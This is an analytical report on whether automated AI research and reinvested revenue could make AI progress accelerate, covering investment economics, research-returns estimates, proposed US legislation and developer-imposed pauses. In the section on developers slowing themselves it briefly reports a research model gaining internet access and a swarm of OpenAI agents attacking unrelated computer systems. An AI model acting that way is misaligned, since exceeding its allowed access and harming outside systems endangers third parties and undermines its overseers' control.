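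In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research group Forethought puts the odds that each loop could keep AI progress accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are rough judgments, but the order makes sense because a second identical factory makes about as many chips as the first, while a second team of researchers often rediscovers what the first team found. The loops most likely to work are also the slowest and need the most money up front, which is inconvenient for investors.

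### Diminishing returns to compute

More compute brings in more revenue, but probably not in proportion, because the customers who value AI most tend to buy first. A simple formula expresses this:

revenue = A × K^b

K is the stock of compute, b measures how strongly revenue responds to it, and A is what better software adds. If b were 1, doubling the compute would double the revenue. Nobody has measured b well, but suppose, as an example, that it is 0.7. Doubling K then multiplies revenue by 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62. With twice as much compute, each unit earns 1.62 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.81 of what it did before, a fall of 19%.

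Better software can offset the loss. To keep revenue per unit of compute constant, A has to rise by about 23% (a factor of 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23) each time the stock of compute doubles.

If software stops improving, growth fades because each expansion lowers revenue per unit, until the cash covers only replacement. With b = 0.7, the same hypothetical industry would stop growing once its stock had roughly doubled.

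If software improves at a steady rate, self-funded growth settles at a steady rate too. If A rises 10% a year, compute can grow 37% a year when b is 0.7 and about 160% a year when b is 0.9. Growth therefore depends as much on customers continuing to find valuable uses for more compute as it does on software.

Growth accelerates only if expansion itself makes software improve faster, for example because extra revenue pays for more research. If every doubling of compute raised A by more than 23%, each unit of compute would earn more after every expansion, and the next expansion would be easier to fund.

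A fall in revenue per unit can also be harmless if units get cheaper. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. With b = 0.7 and no better software, revenue per unit would drop by 30% in a year. But chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which cuts the cost of a unit by 33%, slightly more than enough to compensate. The actual saving is smaller, because buildings and power don't get cheaper at that rate and memory prices have risen.

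Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of the formula. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure costs fell from 1,056% of revenue in 2023 to 160% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The 48% figure must use a narrow definition of these costs, since the $12.1 billion compute bill for the same six months was 74% of revenue. On either measure, revenue per dollar of compute rose while the company bought far more compute, so something more than offset diminishing returns.

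That was not necessarily due to better software. Anthropic may have won customers from rivals, and many businesses were adopting AI for the first time. Neither source of growth can continue forever. Across AI developers in general, revenue has grown about threefold a year, slightly more slowly than the world's AI compute.

### When automated research accelerates

Research also has diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists measure the returns to research effort with r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

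Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the workforce, since the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 0.5, the next doubling of quality takes four times as much effort as the last one, so with only twice the workforce it takes twice as long. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the last.

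| r | Effort for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | Example |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | Dividing line |
| 1.07 | 1.91 times | 4% less | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 11% less | Low central estimate in Chan and colleagues |
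| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 28% less | High central estimate in Chan and colleagues |

The table generously assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The estimates of 1.2 and 1.9 come from past progress in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that at these levels, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation if there were no other obstacles.

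We can roughly estimate r from history by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs, both on a logarithmic scale. If both triple every year, r is 1. But estimates of the yearly efficiency gain across the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold, which would put r between about 1.1 and 2.1 if inputs still triple.

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress that needs no additional chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded from historical evidence that the feedback from AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* then simulated this with a model that holds compute constant, attributes half of recent AI progress to software, and assumes that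 AI labor grows in proportion to software quality. The paper's guess is that there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

These models start from full automation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI asked instead whether AI approaches full automation fast enough. He separated capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do still hold research back. An intelligence explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

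Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide ranges that include failure. An explosion followed in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs. That share was zero when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range and 85% when it was in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

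Estimates based on history may also overestimate the effect of a sudden jump in the workforce. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines what happens if research is hard to divide among many workers. A million AI researchers can't test the second step of an idea until one of them has finished the first, so the acceleration could arrive later than r alone implies.

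### Experiments that need chips

A good idea for a better algorithm is worth little until someone tests it, and testing takes compute. Final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went to experiments. If automated researchers produce ideas a hundred times faster but have a fixed supply of chips, they may spend most of their time waiting for results.

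How serious this obstacle is depends on how large the experiments have to be. On the limited data available, Chan and colleagues conclude that software alone could not set off an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the obstacle mostly disappears. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and automated research could produce better methods for this. One study used changes in the relative prices of labor and experimental compute to estimate how far labor can replace compute, but the results were inconclusive.

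Other evidence suggests that chips matter even when ideas are freely available. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the early stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the scale of frontier models. Some improvements help only when developers use a lot of compute. In the extreme case, a model's ability depends on whichever is scarcer, good algorithms or compute, and progress stalls soon after the number of chips stops growing.

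But developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling. If chips became scarce, they would have a reason to look for improvements that work with fewer chips, and we can't tell from past data how many such improvements exist.

Data and time could also slow the loop. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. Developers get around this in mathematics and programming by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, but biology has fewer such problems. Training runs can also last three months or more, and a larger workforce doesn't shorten them much.

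An experimental bottleneck has an upside for investors because developers who need ever more experiments have to keep buying compute, so the companies that rent it out keep their best customers. If software can instead improve on a fixed stock of chips, AI progress depends less on funding, but only what customers will pay can justify buying the next data center.

### Models that include the money

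Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, built an early formal model of these dynamics in 2023. In his compute-centric model, AI's abilities depend on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. More spending, better chips and better algorithms all raise effective compute. As AI automates more work, it speeds up research on chips and software and increases output, and investors who see the first results spend much more. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

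Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) follows the same chain and adds standard tools from growth economics. Investment produces effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available, and automation raises output. Part of that output goes back into AI. Expanding too quickly costs extra, and the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. Users choose the assumptions, so *GATE* generates scenarios, some with accelerating growth, rather than a single forecast.

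*GATE* assumes that an imaginary planner chooses investments to maximize society's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner also knows what AI will be able to do. Such a planner doesn't care whether the benefit goes to Anthropic or to its customers, but a bondholder cares a great deal. Two optional settings bring the planner closer to how private investors behave. One makes the planner unsure how much compute automation will take, which should hold investment back. The other makes the planner overlook part of the benefit that research brings to others.

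Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that the loops reinforce one another. In their simulation, growth became infinite within six years if AI did all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Infinite growth is impossible, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. The result held even when some tasks were hard to automate, as long as automation of the others advanced fast enough.

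According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on this research, growth becomes explosive when a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. But the AI company may receive only part of the value of that output as revenue. If a customer gains $1.50 from AI and pays 50 cents for it, the economy has grown, but the AI company may have lost money. Explosive growth could therefore in principle begin even if the investors who paid for the data centers did badly.

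### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* contains some of the most detailed figures from inside a frontier developer. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and research tools. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Lines of code exaggerate the gain, because more code does not always mean more progress. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In a wider METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates are uncertain because people find it hard to judge how long work would have taken without AI.

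Tests with fixed goals show larger jumps. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic had a group of agents research how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

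Choosing what to do next has been harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked several models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged that the best model of November 2025 made a better choice than the human 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The selection favors the models, since the human had made a mistake every time, but it doesn't explain the improvement between them.

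Research as a whole speeds up less than the individual tasks that AI takes over. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If the other 74% took as long as before, the whole process would be at most 1.35 times faster (1 ÷ 0.74), even if AI did its share instantly. Tadepalli assumes that researchers can partly compensate by doing more of the tasks that AI does well, and his figures give a limit of about 2.2 times. AI also assists with much of the remaining work, so the actual gain could be higher.

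Cunningham and colleagues used the evidence to test whether the research automation loop can sustain itself. They measured AI ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their calibration, raising the index by one point takes roughly 15% better algorithms. If that one-point gain then makes research 15% more productive, it is enough to produce the next one.

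Claude gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI added nothing to productivity at the start and multiplied it by four at the end, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold. But the effect of each point has probably been growing, because early models were almost useless to researchers, unlike later ones.

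A loop that is too weak to produce acceleration by itself can still do so with help from revenue. In the most complete version of the same model, the strengths of the loops add up, and acceleration requires a total above 1. On the figures above, research automation contributes about 0.6 (9 ÷ 15). The reinvestment loop contributes roughly b, from the revenue formula. If b were 0.7, the total would be about 1.3, which is enough for acceleration.

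This sum is not a forecast, because 0.7 was only an example, the fourfold gain is probably too high, and the model assumes that companies increase their compute in proportion to their revenue. New compute also takes years to build, so acceleration through revenue would be much slower than through software. But the sum does show that the investment surge could sustain itself under weaker conditions than an explosion driven by software alone would require.

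### What Anthropic's filing adds

In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or automating its own research, and the company warns that it would lose to rivals if it failed.

Anthropic warned more specifically on November 2 that it may soon reach a threshold in its own safety policy for dramatic technical progress driven by AI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It based this warning on internal measurements and expectations for its next generation of models, and judged that no current model had crossed the threshold. It also disclosed that it had previously been slow to notice when its research had become much faster.

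The warning is decent evidence that Anthropic's managers take the possibility of AI improving itself seriously, but weaker evidence about when it might happen. Some skeptics regard such language as advertising, since a company selling shares benefits from the idea that its product will soon improve itself. Securities law also punishes companies for leaving out known risks, so their lawyers tend to list too many. If the company itself can miss an acceleration, outside investors will hardly be able to see one in its quarterly results.

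Anthropic also says in the filing that it does not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering a policy change to guarantee this. Supervision would limit the loop, because if people have to understand and approve each step, its speed depends partly on how fast they can read. The models in which AI does all the research would then describe something a leading developer does not intend to do, though a rival might.

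### Who keeps the gains

Better software raises the A in the revenue formula only if the seller can charge for it. Suppose an improvement halves the compute needed for a task. A developer that is alone in having it can keep its price and earn more from each chip. Once every developer has it, competition may cut the price in half, and revenue then rises only if customers use AI more.

Customers already receive most of the benefit. In research that Cunningham and colleagues review, the money people say they would want in return for giving up AI chatbots adds up to far more than AI companies earn. This leaves room for higher prices, but it is hard for any one company to raise them when several good models are on sale.

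Businesses have been slower to see a return. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A company that expects so little won't multiply its AI budget, so the feedback through the wider economy looks weak for now. AI developers' revenue has still tripled every year, probably because much of it comes from programmers and a few other heavy users.

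Rivals can also copy a software advance. Researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and once one team has shown that an improvement is possible, the next team can find it more easily. By contrast, only the owner of a data center earns rent from it. A developer could protect its lead by keeping its best models for internal research, but it would give up the sales that help pay for that research.

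Copying doesn't necessarily reduce investment. If Anthropic is right that it would lose to rivals without automated research, it has to spend on automation even if competition later takes away the profit, and its rivals are in the same position. Such defensive spending gives lenders no assurance of repayment.

### Whether investors will wait

Investors could lose patience before automation pays off. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most AI developers' budgets depend on what investors expect rather than on current revenue. Investors who believe in the loop therefore put money in before the loop is strong. If progress disappoints for a year or two, they may leave, even if the loop would have worked later.

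Forecasts differ on how soon AI might automate its own development. Chan and colleagues describe tentative extrapolations in which AI will be able, by mid-2028, to carry out research projects that take people months. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, were more cautious in August 2025, giving an 8% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave 20%, but neither group had seen the advances of 2026.

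If the optimists are right, Anthropic can probably afford to wait, because its savings would carry it through several years of flat revenue. A developer that still loses money every month on research would need investors to fund it several more times before the end of 2028. The automation loop could therefore save the strongest companies but come too late for the others.

### Whether efficiency could reduce demand for compute

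Investors in data centers also worry about the opposite, that automation will succeed too well. If AI researchers find ways to do the same work with a tenth of the chips, companies that ordered ten times that number could be left with equipment nobody needs.

Whether that happens depends on how much more AI people use when it becomes cheaper. If the compute needed for each task falls by half, demand for chips rises only if the number of tasks more than doubles. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

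So far usage has grown much faster than token prices have fallen, as on Amazon's Bedrock service. Cheaper tokens don't explain all of that growth, because models can also now do more kinds of work. But cloud capacity is still sold out, so efficiency gains haven't left the chips idle.

AI developers may end up with more demand for AI than any other customers. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. As AI systems become more efficient at research, developers have more reason to run them, at least until the experiments or good ideas run out. Demand from ordinary businesses is more limited. An insurer has only so many claims to process, and once AI handles them all, further efficiency gains reduce what the insurer spends on AI.

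Even if cheaper AI raises demand for compute in the long run, the increase may not come soon enough for companies with debts. Suppose the industry plans to expand its compute by 60% a year, and a software improvement suddenly doubles what every existing chip can do. The industry would then have almost 18 months of planned growth without buying more chips. If customers took a year to find uses for the extra capacity, chip orders could fall sharply in the meantime, while rent and interest on the data centers already under construction would still be due.

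## What governments and developers can still stop or rescue

AI companies need land, electricity, chips and legal permission to sell their products, and governments have some control over all of these. But Congress can't end the AI surge by appropriating less, because it doesn't vote on Amazon's or Alphabet's budget. Private funding therefore changes which officials can slow AI down and whether they need a new law to do it.

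### How each power affects spending

| Power | Who decides in the United States | What it changes | New federal law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits | Counties, cities and states | Where and when a data center opens | No |
| Electricity rules | Mostly state regulators and grid operators | When a site gets power and who pays for new lines | No |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Which foreign customers can buy chips | Usually not |
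| Tax treatment | Congress and state legislatures | Cash left over after a purchase | Yes, for federal taxes |
| Public contracts | Government agencies | Developers' revenue | No |
| Approval of models | No federal regulator by statute | Whether a new model can earn money | Yes, for binding rules |

Local refusals mostly move data center construction elsewhere. If one county won't rezone farmland, the company can try the next county and lose months rather than the whole project. Limits in many states at once would be much harder to avoid.

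Delays in getting electricity matter more to data centers than its price. Van Nieuwerburgh put the computing equipment in a 200-megawatt campus at $5.6 billion. If the campus ran constantly and paid, for example, $80 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $140 million a year, and a 50% price rise would add $70 million. If the chips last five years, leaving them idle for a year while the site waits for a grid connection would waste $1.1 billion. A careful company would postpone buying the chips instead, which would reduce spending. Regulators can also discourage speculative projects. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered new large data centers in AEP Ohio's area to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less.

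Export controls have less effect on American construction. They take foreign customers away from chip makers but may leave more chips for buyers at home. The president can tighten or relax them without Congress, though enforcing them is difficult. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that a company called Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

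Tax rules affect how much cash a company needs up front to invest. A law Congress passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $60 billion of servers saves $12.6 billion in tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over six years, it would save the same total but only $2.1 billion in the first year. Getting the cash early is valuable to a company whose free cash flow is already negative.

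As a customer, the government has little power over AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic now earns that much in little more than a day, at the third quarter's rate, so canceling such a contract would hardly affect the surge. The government had more power over the Moon program because NASA was the only buyer for a Moon rocket.

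Binding rules on AI models are still light. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws make developers disclose more but don't limit how much compute they can use. In late September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also backed building more data centers (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

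Voluntary arrangements can still have some influence on developers. The White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think a law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Companies that want export licenses and help with power supplies probably have good reason to cooperate, but an informal system can disappear as soon as the president changes course.

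### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft in September would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

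Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organizations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers use them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

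Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

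A limit on capabilities would let a company keep buying chips but reduce what it gained from using them for research. A limit on inputs could cap research compute directly. Developing future models took 80% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so freezing that spending would remove much of the expected growth in its demand for chips. Even a strict limit wouldn't end data center construction, because Anthropic would still need more chips to serve more customers, and other companies would still need them for ordinary cloud services.

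The draft also includes civil penalties and what its sponsors call "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). An emergency halt could do more financial damage than a limit on construction. If Anthropic had to withdraw all its models for a month, it would lose about $5.7 billion of revenue at the third quarter's rate, while owing an average of $5.9 billion a month on its commitments. It could probably keep selling older models, but lenders would still have to consider the risk of a full halt, and might charge more interest as soon as such a law passed.

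The secretary of commerce would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Congress is unlikely to pass it that soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trump still opposed regulation at that time, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may help, but Trump can veto what they pass. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills.

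### Cutting a budget and restraining an industry

If Congress is deadlocked, a public program eventually runs out of money, but companies such as Microsoft can keep building because no new law restrains them. NASA's funding depended on a new agreement every year. Either house can block a bill to restrain AI companies, and so can the president, unless two-thirds of each house votes to override the veto. If the bill becomes law, a regulator still has to write detailed rules, which companies can challenge in court.

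Public programs can survive deadlock, because Congress often extends last year's funding temporarily when it can't agree on a new budget. Officials can also restrain private companies in some ways without a vote in Congress, such as through export controls and local permits. But these powers suit narrower purposes, such as keeping chips from a rival country or protecting a town's water supply. An official who used them to slow AI research as a whole would probably face a lawsuit.

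Regulation is also less precise than a budget cut. When Congress cut NASA's request by $517 million, it knew how much money the agency would lose. If Congress limits the growth of AI capabilities, it can't know how much investment will fall, because that depends on what investors think the restricted models will earn. Investors might barely react, or they might stop funding new projects long before the rules take effect.

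### When developers slow themselves

Developers can slow down without a law requiring it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would pause some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It says it later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Anthropic followed on November 30, when Dario Amodei announced a training delay (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had postponed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model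 against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned.

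Anthropic has taken another costly step besides delaying pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that it is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The other estimates in the table are Lifland's medians.

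| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

Waiting periods have a larger effect than the pretraining delay because they apply repeatedly as models improve. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so progress doesn't stop. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All the estimates come from one family of models, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

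Even 126 days is far less than Amodei wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. He wrote the essay partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

Short pauses also save little money. Anthropic's commitments for the year from October 2026 average about $8 billion every six weeks, and it owes most of that whether or not it trains a new model. During a pause, it can use the chips for experiments or paying customers. Investors therefore have little reason to fear a pause of a few weeks, but in a pause of a year or more, Anthropic would be paying for research compute it had promised not to use for its main purpose.

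### Why a joint slowdown is hard

Each developer has a strong reason to let someone else slow down first. Amodei writes that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. A company that leads by three months loses half its lead if it delays by six weeks. Its customers can switch to a rival, leaving it less money for the next model. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

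The companies could break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output or hold back products, because such agreements tend to raise prices. A court could see a promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to postpone better models as very similar, even if their motive was safety. Each company can decide on its own to slow down, but then it can't rely on the others to do the same. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could grant an exemption or, more simply, impose the same limit on everyone, so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

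A national limit would still leave competition with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if China was determined to race, and then as slowly as possible.

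*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is a good argument for a short slowdown, since some Chinese progress depends on copying. But Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries, and over several years these would probably matter more.

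### The backstop dispute and smaller subsidies

Governments can also keep the surge going. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could make AI chips easier to finance. After strong criticism, Friar said OpenAI wasn't seeking one. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI and argued that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

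Lenders charge less interest on a federally guaranteed loan because the Treasury covers their losses. If a guarantee reduced the interest rate on a $27 billion loan by 1.5 percentage points, the borrower would save $405 million a year, but taxpayers would take on the risk. American budget law normally requires Congress to appropriate the expected cost of a federal loan guarantee at the start, so a large program would need political approval that private funding does not.

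Sacks's argument is convincing when one badly run company fails, but less so in a sudden stop, when the companies that should take over the customers and data centers might also be short of money. The government has shown that it will make exceptions for firms it considers strategic. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, mostly by converting grants it had already promised.

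Smaller subsidies are common. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, is one of many states that exempt qualifying equipment from sales tax. If the tax rate were 6%, for example, the exemption would save the owner of that 200-megawatt campus $336 million on computing equipment, but the owner would still have to raise $5.6 billion for the equipment itself. Such subsidies probably influence which state gets a data center more than whether a company builds one.

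Europe and China use more public money to direct investment. The European Commission plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centers funded jointly with companies, for about €30 billion. That is roughly half of Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. The plan could give European researchers and companies better access to computing power, but it couldn't replace American private investment.

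China combines state and company money. In 2024 its government set up the third phase of a national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), much of it from the finance ministry and state-owned banks. Alibaba, a private company, promised in 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. The state money mainly supports domestic chip production, which private investors might consider too risky. Beijing can keep up state funding through a market slump more easily than Washington can, but Alibaba still has to earn most of the money it invests.

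### What a national AI project could buy

A government could go much further and take over the frontier effort. In late 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI its top recommendation. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates what such a project could achieve if the US government started it and brought private compute under one organization. Berg and Ho neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

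They based their budget on the Manhattan Project and NASA. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would have cost about $122 billion a year in 2025, and matching NASA's 1960s peak about $244 billion. They put NASA's share at 0.8% of GDP, twice Stine's figure for Apollo, because they counted the whole agency.

The larger budget would last three years. Berg and Ho assumed that 80% of it would go to hardware and that each dollar would buy 30% more computing power every year. Measured at first-year prices, the effective hardware budget is:

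0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $779 billion

The first method started from 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second for each dollar of hardware, doubled that because newer chips can train with less precise numbers, and assumed that a training run would achieve 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. Over 100 days, that gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and a run of 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. The headline estimate, 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. A run of that size would have put the United States about two years ahead of the trend at the time.

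The training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible because American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. Research would be harder to speed up, because developers normally run a series of smaller experiments before risking so much compute on one model. A war over Taiwan could create the political will for the project while cutting off the supply of chips.

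Private spending has since overtaken this budget. Three years at $244 billion come to $732 billion, about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 alone. Although not all of that money goes to AI, a national project funded at Apollo's share of GDP could no longer outspend the industry.

A national project could still concentrate compute in a way that no company does. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute to develop future models in the first half of 2026, or about $19 billion at an annual rate. A national project with $244 billion a year would have more than twelve times as much, and it wouldn't need any of its chips to serve customers. Berg and Ho estimated that merging existing private compute would by itself make the largest project four to five times bigger, which would move progress forward by about a year. The project could only partly rescue private investment.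 If the five hyperscalers' 2026 capex of $755 billion fell by half, the public money would replace about two-thirds of the loss.

### Rivalry and public anger

Competition with China is the best reason to expect such a rescue. A president who believed China was about to overtake the United States might be unwilling to let frontier research shrink because investors had lost confidence. The government could start quickly by buying compute for defense agencies or taking stakes in struggling companies, and idle data centers would be cheap in a slump.

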